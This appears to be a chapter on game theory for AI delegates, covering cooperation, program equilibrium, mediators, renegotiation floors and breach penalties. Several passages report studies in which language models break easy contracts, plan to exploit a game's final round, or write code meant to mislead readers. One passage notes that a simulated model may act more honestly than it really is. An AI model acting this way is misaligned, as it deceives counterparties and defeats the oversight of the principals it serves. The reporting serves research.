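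A language model can be used without being given such a rule, so experiments are needed to find out how it behaves without one. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 180 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and another 54 play against each other. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. A player who defected against a cooperator got 37, and the cooperator got nothing. Each round had an 80% chance of leading to another. The threshold for grim trigger to sustain cooperation, which was 1/2 in the capacity example, is (37 − 30)/(37 − 17) = 0.35 here. The 80% chance of another round is well above that, so grim trigger could easily sustain cooperation.

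GPT-5.2 nearly always opened with cooperation and rarely defected first. In games without chat, it punished almost every defection, for 2.4 rounds on average. It kept punishing until the game ended in about 60% of cases. People punished less often and for 0.5 to 1.5 rounds on average. If signals are unreliable, long punishments like the model's could lower payoffs. In an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler, on which Anwar and Georgalos based theirs, signals of the partner's move were wrong 10% of the time. Nearly all the people who could talk before every round used lenient, forgiving strategies.

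Retaliation alone did not make people cooperate reliably. Without chat, they cooperated in 49% of rounds, and Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40% of them always defected. The share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three, so some people may have learned from the punishment. A single chat before each game had a much larger effect, raising people's cooperation to 84%.

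In games where the two sides could chat before every round, Anwar and Georgalos found 108 cases in which one side had threatened to punish a defection and the other then defected. The side that had made the threat carried it out in only half of them. In their abstract, they attribute this to the human participants, but the figure pools people and AI, and their percentages imply that GPT-5.2 made about 545 of the 559 threats in these games. GPT-5.2 therefore probably left many defections unpunished when it could discuss them. According to renegotiation theory, such leniency can undermine cooperation, but people still cooperated in 85% of rounds.

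*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports a much smaller test in which a language model punished a betrayal and then resumed cooperating. Two competitors each chose a quantity, and their combined earnings were highest when both held back to 3.75. The experimenters made one competitor betray the other by choosing 5.625. The language model responded with 5, the quantity both would choose in a single-round equilibrium, and returned to 3.75 when the betrayer cut its quantity to 2.5. The punishment was mild and credible, but the test covered only one scripted betrayal.

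In other experiments, nobody punished cheating. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) had language models play experts and their customers for 16 rounds. An expert could overcharge, sell unnecessary treatment, or provide too little. Repeated dealings did little to restrain dishonest experts because the customers did not enforce honesty. Customers in such markets often can't judge what they have bought, whereas GPT-5.2 saw exactly what its partner had done.

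A delegate may also break agreements itself and deserve punishment. Sajja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had language models negotiate a catering supply contract and then carry it out over several weeks. The models broke contracts with cooperative partners in 16–90% of episodes, depending on the model and the setting, even when the terms were easy to meet. Telling them not to, or giving them an institutional incentive, cut the rate to 2.8–13.1% but significantly lowered their earnings. A principal that wants its delegate to honour agreements should say so in the mandate.

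The option to punish doesn't guarantee cooperation either. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), groups of models decided how much to pay into a common pot and could then punish one another. Punishment was available throughout, but even advanced reasoning models never cooperated until they could exchange messages, and then they coordinated perfectly. As with the human players, talk seems to have helped the models establish cooperation, which punishment can only protect afterwards.

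Many models take into account that punishment stops working at a known end. One model in the same study explained that it would keep its tokens in the last round because nobody could punish it later. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), where only reputation restrained sellers, every seller planned to take advantage of the end of the game. The study measured the sellers' plans as well as their actions. But Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found no last-round defection in the older Qwen 2.5 models. They cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but ignored the round number. A principal can't count on newer models to keep cooperating in the last round, and would do better not to announce when the dealings will stop.

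### Partners who can change their names

All these punishments work only if the offender is still there the next day and its partner recognises it. If a delegate can Cheat, disappear and return under a new name to partners who Honour with strangers, it gets 5 every day and is never punished.

Charging K for a new name deters such a delegate only if dK ≥ 2, because the delegate gains 2 by cheating and pays K one round later. At d = 0.8, the name must cost at least 2.5, which is nearly as much as a round of cooperation is worth.

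If delegates can easily change their names, partners can discourage this by distrusting strangers. Suppose two delegates who don't know each other both Cheat for two rounds before they start to Honour. A delegate that takes a new name then loses 2 in each of these rounds, so it no longer gains by Cheating and changing its name if 2d + 2d² ≥ 2, or d is at least 0.62. But every honest newcomer also loses 2 in each of these rounds. At d = 0.8, that amounts to 3.6 of the 15 that cooperation from the start would be worth. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in their 2001 paper "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms".

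Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, add that a good reputation can also tempt a delegate to steal. A long, clean record attracts more business, which gives the delegate more to lose by misbehaving, but customers also entrust it with more that it could take. In their model, the delegate repeatedly chooses between serving customers honestly and taking part of what they have entrusted to it, then starting again from a worse position. Reputation alone prevents theft only if the lost business and the cost of starting again outweigh the gain from stealing. Requiring a deposit from the delegate makes theft less attractive, but it also makes honest work more expensive and can reduce the effort the delegate puts into it.

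Markets for AI agents already face the problem of false identities. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for public registries on the Ethereum blockchain, where agents can record their identities and rate one another. According to *AgentValve* (2026), its contracts have been running since January 2026, and the median fee for submitting feedback is about $0.055 on Ethereum and less than half a cent on BNB Chain, another blockchain. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that most registered identities were placeholders, not working agents. It also found widespread signs that ratings were being manipulated through Sybil attacks, in which one party uses many false identities. A party that does this can gain a good reputation without first dealing honestly, and then cheat.

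Even genuine ratings may support cooperation less than expected. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among language models, found that reputation was significantly less effective than repeated meetings between the same two agents. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. Under reputation, they also tended to cooperate more when further rounds were less likely, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

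The most direct remedy is to attach the record to the principal, who is much harder to replace than a delegate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests tying every agent to a verified principal in a way that other agents can see, and giving each person at most one basic credential. Partners could then recognise a renamed delegate, and a rating system could ignore twenty endorsements from one principal. Where verification isn't possible, a principal can limit what it risks. *AgentValve* proposes a network in which agents extend limited amounts of trust to one another, so creating false identities in one part of the network does not increase what honest agents risk there.

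The victim's side needs a lasting record too. In Anwar and Georgalos' experiment, GPT-5.2 started every game with no memory of the previous ones, so it usually cooperated at the start of a game even with a person who had exploited it in the last one. A principal that restarts its delegate each day should give it the log of who cheated the day before.

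## Agents that can read each other's programs

Repeated dealings deter cheating only if the two firms will meet again and recognise each other. Software delegates can instead show each other their programs before either one moves. Each program can include the punishment for cheating, so the punishment can take effect in the same encounter.

People also make commitments that depend on what others commit to. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites legal contracts, which each party promises to honour if the other does, and sellers' promises to match any competitor's price. If every seller makes that promise, no seller gains by undercutting the others, and they can all charge what a monopolist would, at their customers' expense.

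### A program that recognises its copy

Suppose the two firms in the capacity example deal with each other only once. Each principal submits a program, and each program receives the text of the other before it chooses a move. Both principals submit this one:

*Honour if the other program is identical to this one. Otherwise, Block.*

Each program detects that the other is a copy of itself, so both Honour and each principal gets 3. A principal that submits any other program faces a partner that Blocks, so it gets at most 0. Neither principal can gain by changing its program, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*.

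Write p₁(p₂) for the move that program p₁ makes after reading p₂. The pair (p₁\*, p₂\*) is a program equilibrium if

u₁(p₁\*(p₂\*), p₂\*(p₁\*)) ≥ u₁(p₁(p₂\*), p₂\*(p₁)) for every program p₁ the first principal could submit,

and the matching condition holds for the second principal. The first principal's program appears twice on each side, because changing it can also change the partner's move. In the payoff table, Cheat is still better than Honour against any fixed move by a partner who doesn't Block, but the partner's move is no longer fixed.

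The economist Preston McAfee described a program like this for the prisoner's dilemma in 1984. Tennenholtz developed the general theory in *Program equilibrium* (2004). The theory relies on an idea he traces to von Neumann, that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare.

A threat to Block forever is not credible in repeated dealings, but it can be when agents can read each other's programs, because the program Blocks automatically, whatever its principal prefers at that point. The threat is credible only if nobody can replace a program after the other side has read it.

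Two programs that always Cheat are also an equilibrium, so readable programs make a payoff of 3 possible but don't guarantee it. Tennenholtz's folk theorem shows how much else is possible. As *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* summarises it, the theorem covers any payoffs that two parties can produce by randomising independently, provided each gets at least its punishment value. All such payoffs are equilibrium payoffs, even in a single encounter. Each program plays its part if the other program has the expected text, and otherwise plays the strategy that holds the other party to its punishment value. (If that strategy is random, the program must draw its random numbers only when it runs, or the other side could read them in advance.)

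Suppose the first firm's program flips a coin between Honour and Cheat if the second firm's program has the expected text, and otherwise Blocks. The second firm's program Honours if the first's has the expected text, and otherwise Blocks. The average payoffs are 4 and 1.5. The second firm would prefer 3, but if it used any other program, the first firm's program would Block and the second firm would get at most 0. As in the folk theorem for repeated games, a principal can count only on its punishment value, but here the parties don't need to be patient or uncertain about when their dealings will end.

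Delegates can reach some outcomes only by sharing a coin flip. In the data-centre example, the principals can each average 1.5 only if the delegates go to site A together half the time and to site B together the other half. If each flipped its own coin, they would sometimes go to different sites. Adam Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem to shared coins in 2010.

### Programs that are not identical

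If one firm's programmer adds a space or renames a variable, the two programs no longer match. Both Block, and each principal gets −1, which is worse than the 1 it would have got without the scheme. A program that Cheats after a mismatch is safer. The principals then lose only the benefit of cooperating, and a partner who deviates still gets at most 1 instead of 3. But the principals must still agree on the exact text in advance.

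One way around this is to look for a proof of what the other program will do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DupocBot searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no other program can exploit DupocBot.

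When DupocBot meets its copy, each program seems to be waiting for the other. Yet Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that both cooperate if the length limit is large enough. Suppose a short enough proof existed that both cooperate. Both programs would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The programs' own text thus shows that if the statement is provable, it is true. By a result in logic called Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove this much about a statement can also prove the statement itself. (The full argument has to keep track of the lengths of the proofs.)

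Programs can also simulate each other. If each program always ran the other before acting, neither would finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that sometimes acts without running a simulation. In the capacity example, it Honours with a small probability ε without simulating the other program. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it, Honours if the simulated program Honours, and Cheats if not.

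When two such programs meet, each level of simulation has a chance ε of being the last. The last level Honours and every level above copies it, so both programs always Honour. With ε at 5%, this takes 20 levels on average. A partner who always Cheats gets 5 one time in 20 and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.2. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, with the simulation replacing the previous round. In this game, the same limit applies to both. No other program does better against this one if ε is at most 1/3, and tit-for-tat works in repeated dealings if each round has at most a 1/3 chance of being the last.

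Two such programs don't need to have the same text, or even use the same programming language if each can run the other. But the simulated delegate must behave as it would in the real encounter, and a language model that detects that it is being simulated may appear more honest than it is.

### Mediators

A *mediator* can produce the same result without either side reading the other's program. *CoopEval* defines a mediator as a trusted third party to which players can hand over their decisions. The mediator sees which players have done so and acts for them, following a plan everyone knows beforehand. A navigation service could do this for drivers by planning the routes of everyone who follows its directions.

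In the capacity example, the mediator could Honour for both firms if both sign up, and Cheat for a firm that signs up alone. If both sign up, each gets 3. A firm that stays out gets at most 1. Signing up is never worse for a firm than Cheating itself, because the mediator Cheats for it whenever its partner stays out. A delegate can therefore sign up without predicting what its partner will do. A mediator that Blocked outsiders would punish them more severely, but would also leave a firm that signed up alone with −1.

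The firms must trust the mediator to follow its plan, and the mediator must control the machines of the firms that sign up. A program equilibrium requires neither this trust nor this control, but both sides must be able to read and verify each other's programs.

*CoopEval* tested mediators with six language models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In single encounters without a mediator or similar arrangement, the models consistently defected. Mediators and contracts were the most effective ways to get capable models to cooperate. The models mostly explained their choices by self-interest, which suggests that they cooperated because the mediator made cooperation benefit them. Cooperation also rose in a simulated population where the more successful models became more common.

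Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, propose that mediators act earlier, when principals choose their delegates. In one invented example, two principals choose between expensive and cheap models for a contract negotiation, and the second can also add a tool that looks up market prices. In the only equilibrium, both choose cheap models, the second adds the tool, and each gets 3.90. If the platform bans the tool, the first gets 4.62 and the second 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second principal loses 0.05, so a mediator that maximises the total doesn't protect every principal's payoff floor.

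In another of their examples, both delegates need to use the same message format, but the principals prefer different ones. The first principal gets 5 and the second gets 3 if both use free text, and the reverse if both use a structured format. Each gets −2 if the formats differ. The platform promises a bonus of 8 to a principal that chooses free text when the other doesn't. Free text is then the best choice for each principal whatever the other does, so both choose it and the platform never pays the bonus, though someone still has to decide which principal gets the 5.

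### When both delegates insist

Without a mediator, two principals that submit readable programs face the same difficulty. Many pairs of programs are equilibria, and each principal may pick its program from a different pair. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, illustrates this with the *Scheduling Game*, in which two principals want to meet and their delegates must choose the same time slot out of three.

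| What the delegates choose | First principal gets | Second principal gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They choose different slots | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each principal believes that the other's program will choose the other's favourite slot but give way to a program that always insists on a different one. Each principal's best reply is then a program that always insists on their own favourite. If both principals use such a program, one delegate chooses Slot 1, the other chooses Slot 2, and both principals get 0.

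DiGiovanni and colleagues call this a *subjective equilibrium*. Each program is the best choice given what its principal believes, even though both beliefs are wrong. Readable programs can make this problem worse. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton point out in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that an aggressive commitment is more tempting when the other side can verify it.

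### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé address this problem by wrapping a principal's *default*, the program it would otherwise have submitted, in a second program that can renegotiate.

1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it plays its default.
2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If that outcome is inefficient, it looks up the improvement it is willing to accept.
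4. If both programs name the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, both play their defaults.

In the Scheduling Game, both programs might replace any mismatch with Slot 3. Two delegates that would have insisted on different slots then get 1 each instead of 0. This is a safe Pareto improvement because neither principal can end up worse off than under the two defaults. A delegate that insists on a slot still gets it against a program that gives way, because the defaults then produce an efficient outcome, which the programs don't change.

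The programs must still name the same improvement, but one might name Slot 1 and the other Slot 2. Agreement is more likely if each program instead names a set of outcomes it would accept. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule selects an outcome that no other outcome in the overlap improves on. The first program could accept Slot 1 and every outcome that is worse for both sides. It would then get 3 from a partner that accepts Slot 1, and could still reach a smaller improvement with one that does not.

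The principals also need a common selection rule, but they have little reason to argue over which one. If the rule favours one side, the other can shrink its set until the two sets share only the outcome that a different rule would have chosen.

### The Pareto meet minimum

The *Pareto meet minimum* gives each party the lowest payoff it gets in any Pareto-efficient outcome. If E is the set of efficient outcomes, party i's part of it is

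min over a in E of uᵢ(a).

In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are Slot 1, Slot 2 and any lottery between them. The first principal's lowest payoff among these is 1, at Slot 2, and the second's is also 1, at Slot 1. The Pareto meet minimum is therefore (1, 1), the same payoffs as Slot 3. Slot 3 isn't efficient, because tossing a coin between Slots 1 and 2 would give each principal 2 on average.

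DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that principals can secure at least these payoffs by choosing the programs that look best to them individually. Their theorem has these premises:

- Both principals know all the payoffs and which moves and programs are available.
- They submit their programs at the same time, and neither treats its own choice as evidence about the other's.
- Each program can read the other exactly, always finishes running, and can't change afterwards.
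- The parties can use shared lotteries, so that they can reach any payoffs between those in the table.
- If the overlap grows by outcomes that are at least as good for everyone as the one the selection rule had picked, the new pick is no worse for anyone.
- Each principal is certain that the other's program won't punish willingness to renegotiate. A program that never renegotiates treats a wrapped program exactly as it would treat the default inside it. A program that does renegotiate doesn't remove outcomes from its set because the other side has added the ones described below.
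- A principal that expects the same payoff from two programs chooses the one that accepts more outcomes.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose the two programs' sets don't overlap, so both principals would get 0. The first program now also accepts the outcomes from (1, 1) to (3, 1), which give the second principal exactly 1 and its own principal at least 1. If the second program accepts none of them, nothing changes. If it accepts some, both principals get more than 0, so the first principal can't lose by adding them. The second principal can reason the same way and add the outcomes from (1, 1) to (1, 3). Both sets now contain (1, 1), so the programs agree on at least that.

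The outcomes a program adds must depend on what would have happened without them. Suppose the programs would have agreed on a lottery that yields Slot 1 four times in five and no meeting otherwise, worth 2.4 to the first principal and 0.8 to the second. If both programs also accepted (1, 1), the selection rule could pick that instead, because neither outcome is better for both sides. The first principal would then lose 1.4. The first program therefore reads the other's set before adding anything. Here it would add only outcomes that give its own principal at least 2.4 and the second exactly 1.

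It also adds nothing that gives the second principal more than 1. If it also offered (2, 2), the second principal might stop accepting (3, 1) to get (2, 2).

The result resembles the limiting case of Yudkowsky's proposal for negotiators who disagree about what is fair. In that case, each side gets what the other thinks it deserves. According to Macé and colleagues, the proposal also guarantees the Pareto meet minimum if everyone follows it, but Yudkowsky did not prove that each side would want to follow it. Rabin had earlier proved a similar guarantee for people who talk before they play, assuming they know each other's strategies.

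The floor's value depends on the game. In the capacity example, one firm gets 0 in the efficient outcome where the other gets 5, so the Pareto meet minimum is (0, 0), which is no higher than the security level. In the desert example, it is also efficient for an armed country to take the desert from an unarmed one, so the Pareto meet minimum is −5 for each country, which is worse than war. The floor helps most when even the least favourable deal is much better than failing to agree.

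### Whether willingness goes unpunished

The premise about punishment is the least certain. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé defend it by arguing that the second principal has no reason to punish an addition that takes nothing away from it. This is correct if the second principal's set is fixed. But the second principal chooses its set, and a payoff floor may change that choice by reducing the loss from failure.

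Suppose the second principal can accept a coin toss worth 2 or insist on Slot 2, which is worth 3 to it, and believes the first will give way with probability p. Without a floor, failure yields 0, so insisting is better only if 3p > 2, or p > 2/3. With a floor, failure yields 1, so insisting is better if 3p + (1 − p) > 2, or p > 1/2. A principal that puts the chance at 60% would therefore accept the coin toss without a floor but insist with one. If the first principal doesn't give way after all, its willingness to renegotiate leaves it with 1 instead of 2.

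A program could guard against this by adding outcomes only when the other program doesn't demand more in response. The published proof doesn't cover such programs, and DiGiovanni and colleagues leave open which plausible conditions would violate its premises.

### Why the floor is no higher

The theorem guarantees each principal only 1, even though a coin toss would give both 2, because a principal's beliefs can satisfy every premise and still make it unwilling to let the other side get more than its Pareto meet minimum. If the first principal thinks the second will probably accept (3, 1), accepting (2, 2) as well could only lower its payoff. If the second likewise thinks the first will probably accept (1, 3), they end up at (1, 1).

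Renegotiating several times doesn't solve this, even if every round must improve on the last. Suppose each principal believes the other will concede a little more in every round and offer nearly everything in the last one. Each principal's best plan is then to make the smallest concession that keeps the talks going. If both do this, their payoffs improve every round but end only slightly above (1, 1). DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that, for any number of rounds, some beliefs consistent with the premises leave the parties arbitrarily close to the Pareto meet minimum. A higher floor would need stronger assumptions about the principals' beliefs.

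### A counterparty that will not renegotiate

The guarantee disappears if the second principal submits a program that always chooses Slot 2 and can't renegotiate. The first program then plays its default, and if that default always chooses Slot 1, both principals get 0. Unlike a security level, the floor of 1 therefore depends on which program the other principal submits.

The first principal's security level in the Scheduling Game is 3/7, or about 0.43. Its delegate guarantees this expected payoff by choosing Slot 1 with probability 1/7 and each of the other two slots with probability 3/7. Against a program that always chooses Slot 2, the delegate can get 1 by also choosing Slot 2. But if the delegate's program gives way to every program that insists on a slot, any principal that reads it will insist on the slot it prefers.

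The default could instead give way with a probability slightly below 2/3, by the same logic as Yudkowsky's rule for excessive demands. An insisting principal then averages just under 2, less than it would get by agreeing to a coin toss. If it insists anyway, the first principal averages about 0.67, which is less than the 1 it would get by always giving way but more than its security level.

### Delegates that can read only part of a program

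A principal may let others see a delegate's instructions but not the language model that follows them, or answer questions about a program without showing it. Duclaux and colleagues model such cases by giving each program a list of probabilities for which program the other side has submitted, instead of that program's text. If the list always puts 100% on the right program, the programs are fully readable. If the list is the same whatever the other side submits, it gives no information, and the principals are in effect playing the original game. In their simulated prisoner's dilemmas, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and led to more cooperation when successful programs spread through a population.

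The capacity example shows roughly how accurate the reading must be. Suppose each delegate runs a check on the other's program, Honours if it passes, and Cheats if it fails. If the check wrongly fails honest programs one time in ten, two honest delegates average 2.89 each. A program that always Cheats but passes with probability x averages 1 + 4x. This is less than 2.89 if x is below about 47%, so even a fairly unreliable check can support cooperation. But x has to be the pass rate of the most convincing cheating program anyone could write, which may be much higher than an ordinary cheating program's.

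Renegotiation needs more information, because each program must work out the default outcome and the other's set of acceptable outcomes. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that each program can read the other exactly, and leave weaker forms of reading to future work. Delegates built on language models could play out their defaults in a test run and then renegotiate the result. However, a delegate that knows the result may not count has less reason to avoid a clash.

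An agent that shows its program can also reveal its principal's price limit to a counterparty that will exploit it. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both sides already know all the payoffs. Macé and colleagues expect that extending the result to private information would be straightforward, using commitments that reveal the information only under certain conditions.

### Language models as readers and writers of programs

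Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models predict what a program will do. Each model read the code of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, taken from a public library, and judged whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner who always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% correct after the experimenters removed comments and hid the programs' names, and 84% after they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models found programs that make random choices significantly harder to judge.

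Newer models probably make fewer mistakes. But nobody wrote these 239 programs to fool a reader, so the results are weak evidence of how well a model would judge the most convincing cheating program. Predicting a program's response to a partner that always cooperates is also easier than predicting its response to another program that reads code.

In a second experiment, agents built on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for each other to read. The agents played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid, gain by taking coins of their own colour, and hurt the other player by taking coins of that player's colour. They rewrote their programs for each of ten matches after seeing the opponent's previous code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception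 where it helped.

All three types generally earned most against the agents told not to deceive. The other two types exploited those agents only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Only the deceptive agents regularly wrote code designed mainly to mislead a reader. In a simulation where successful types spread, the pure payoff maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable.

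The programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first match and much less later. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents soon found that variants of tit-for-tat did nearly as well as anything else, and they dropped the code that inspected their opponents. Much of the cooperation in this experiment may therefore have come from repeated play. A test of program equilibrium in the strict sense would have each agent submit one program for a single move, with no later match in which to respond.

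## Contracts with penalties for breach

Two firms that deal only once and can't read each other's programs can sign a contract that a third party enforces, such as a court, a marketplace or a program that controls their payments. With repeated dealings or readable programs, the parties have to punish breaches themselves. Under a contract, the victim doesn't have to hurt itself to punish a breach, and the threat of a penalty works even on a partner who doesn't care about future dealings.

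Suppose the firms in the capacity example agree that whoever Cheats must pay the other a penalty F, and that the enforcer detects cheating with probability q. Against a partner who Honours, Cheating now earns 5 − qF on average, and Honouring still earns 3. Honouring is at least as good if

qF ≥ 2.

The probability of detection times the penalty must be at least the gain from cheating. If the gain is 2 and the enforcer catches half of all breaches, the penalty must be at least 4.

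The payment also makes Honouring less risky. Without a contract, a firm that Honours while its partner Cheats gets 0. With a penalty of 4, it gets 2 in compensation on average. If both Cheat, the payments cancel out on average and each firm gets 1, as before. With any penalty above 4, a firm therefore does better by Honouring than by Cheating, whichever of the two its partner does.

Enforcers also sometimes penalise honest firms by mistake. If this happens with probability f, a firm that Honours pays fF on average, and the condition becomes (q − f)F ≥ 2. With q at 1/2 and f at 1/10, the minimum penalty rises from 4 to 5. Two honest firms lose nothing on average from these mistakes, because each receives the penalties the other pays, whereas both lost when they responded to false alarms by Blocking. If the enforcer kept the penalties, each honest firm would lose 0.5 a round on average.

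The enforcer must also be able to collect the penalty. A firm with only 3 to lose is deterred no more by a penalty of 4 than by a penalty of 3, so the enforcer would have to catch two breaches in three to deter it. A short-lived delegate usually has nothing to lose. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a framework for limiting what AI agents consume, therefore does not sanction such agents. An outside monitor checks an agent's consumption after each step and halts the agent if it has exceeded its limit, which prevents further losses but does not compensate anyone. Responsibility falls on whoever allocated the resources.

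In Sajja and Zimmermann's study, language models often broke supply contracts that were easy to keep. They conclude that an economy of AI agents will need real institutional incentives, and warn that without them, both the agents and the people behind them may encourage breaches for the extra profit.

### Why the largest penalty is not always best

Higher penalties deter more breaches, but the penalty should not always be as high as possible, because some breaches create value and a very high penalty would deter those too. In the capacity example, cheating gains one firm 2 and costs the other 3, so a breach always destroys value. A very high penalty would do little harm there, except that the enforcer's mistakes would do more damage.

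Suppose a seller has promised goods to a buyer, who loses 10 if they don't arrive. Before delivery, another customer makes an offer that would leave the seller better off by g, before any penalty. If the seller accepts, the seller and the buyer together gain g − 10. If the seller must pay the buyer a penalty of P for breaking the contract, the seller breaks it when g is greater than P. A penalty of 10 therefore makes the seller break the contract only when the two gain overall, which lawyers and economists call an *efficient breach*. If g is 14, the seller pays the buyer 10 and keeps 4, and the buyer is no worse off than if the goods had arrived.

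The table assumes that every value of g between 0 and 20 is equally likely. The gains are averages, measured against a contract that nobody can leave.

| Penalty | Chance that the seller leaves | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10.00 | −10.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 80% | 6.40 | −4.80 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 50% | 2.50 | 0.00 | 2.50 |
| 15 | 25% | 0.63 | 1.25 | 1.88 |
| 20 | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

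A buyer who could choose only the penalty would choose 15. Both sides would do better with a penalty of 10 and a price 1.5 lower, which would give the buyer a gain of 1.5 and the seller a gain of 1. A delegate should therefore negotiate the penalty and the price together.

The parties can also correct an excessive penalty afterwards. If the penalty is 20 and g is 14, the seller can offer the buyer 12 for a release, and each gains 2. But a buyer who doesn't know g may hold out for 18, which the seller will refuse because it exceeds g. If the penalty were 10, the seller could breach and pay it without further talks.

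A seller who announces that it is leaving can't escape detection, so a payment of 10 is enough. If it can hide the breach half the time, the penalty must be 20 to have the same effect. A contract can set a moderate payment for leaving openly and a much higher one for breaches that the other side has to discover. The law may limit the higher payment, since American courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed penalty far above any reasonable estimate of the loss.

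### Paying to leave

Sandholm and Lesser (1996), in *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol*, proposed *levelled-commitment contracts* for software agents. Such a contract sets a price for the work and a penalty for each side. Either side may leave at any time, for any reason, by paying its penalty to the other. A penalty of zero makes the contract meaningless, and a very high one makes it fully binding.

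An alternative is a *contingency contract*, which lists future events and what each side must do if they occur. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, doubt that software agents could rely on it. The principal may not know all the events that matter, or may find it too laborious to program them in. The contract may also have to cover combinations of events, so the number of cases can become very large. And if only one side can observe an event, that side may lie about it. A right to leave avoids these problems because each side decides for itself whether its circumstances have changed enough to justify leaving.

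In the main example, a customer needs a task done and a supplier could do it. After they decide whether to sign a contract, each will receive an offer from somebody else. The customer's alternative will cost between 0 and 100, and the supplier's will pay between 0 and 110, with every value equally likely. If they don't sign, the customer expects to pay 50 and the supplier expects to earn 55, so no binding price suits both.

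Now suppose they agree on a price of 52.5, with a penalty of 30 for the customer and 20 for the supplier. The supplier must decide first whether to leave. If it stays, the customer leaves whenever its alternative costs less than 22.5, since 22.5 plus the penalty of 30 equals the price. This happens with probability 0.225. A supplier with an outside offer of b therefore leaves if

b − 20 > 0.225 × (b + 30) + 0.775 × 52.5,

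which means that b must be above 87.0. The left side is what it gets by leaving. The right side is what it can expect by staying, including the chance that the customer leaves first and pays it 30.

On average the customer now pays 45.8 instead of 50, and the supplier earns 61.7 instead of 55. Both gain because they tend to keep the contract when neither has a good alternative and to leave it when one does.

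The parties don't always leave a contract when they should. A supplier who ignored the customer's decision would leave for any offer above 72.5. Suppose the supplier's offer is 80 and the customer's alternative costs 40. The supplier stays, hoping that the customer will leave, but the customer stays too and pays the supplier 52.5. If the supplier had left, it would have kept 60 after paying the penalty, and the customer would have paid only 20 after receiving it. In this example, waiting for the other side to leave lowers the parties' combined average gain from 12.8 to 10.9. If they always did what was best for both together, they would gain 15.2 on average.

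When the outside offers have known limits, the best levelled-commitment contract still can't be worse than a binding one, because the parties can set penalties so high that nobody leaves. Sandholm and Lesser also prove that both sides can do strictly better if the customer might find an alternative that costs less than the supplier expects to earn elsewhere. The proof follows the same logic as the penalty of 10. If the parties raise the price slightly and set the customer's penalty to the new price minus the supplier's expected outside earnings, the supplier averages the new price whether the customer stays or leaves. The customer leaves only when its alternative costs less than those expected earnings, and if the price increase is small enough, its average savings exceed the increase.

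If the two sides can choose when to announce their decisions, each wants to go last, because it can then collect the other's penalty without paying its own. Sandholm and Lesser suggest that each side send its decision in encrypted form and release the key only after receiving the other's message. They also suggest penalties that rise with time, because delegates could otherwise leave and rejoin contracts endlessly.

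A low penalty for leaving a contract early also saves computation, because an agent can bid on a rough estimate and calculate the contract's value carefully only if it wins. It might also help an agent that is unsure what its principal wants. The agent could sign, ask the principal, and pay the penalty to leave if it had misjudged.

All this depends on setting the penalties well. In *Negotiation Over Decommitment Penalty*, An and Lesser (2011) simulated markets in which buyers and suppliers negotiated the penalty along with the price. They compared the results with those for preset penalties, which were either fixed amounts from 0 to 40 or a percentage of the price. The table gives the cost ratios (lower is better).

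| Agents in the market | Negotiated penalty | Best preset penalty | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any immediate gain | 2.16 | 2.53 | 3.84 |
| Plan ahead | 3.11 | 3.55 | 3.84 |
| A random mixture | 2.78 | 3.17 | 3.78 |

Negotiated penalties did best with all three groups of agents. A single preset penalty doesn't adjust for differences in the parties' costs and prospects. The agents that planned ahead did worse as a group than the simpler ones, so clever bargaining didn't make the market more efficient. An and Lesser programmed the agents' strategies themselves, and the results may not hold for language models.

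### Contracts between learning programs

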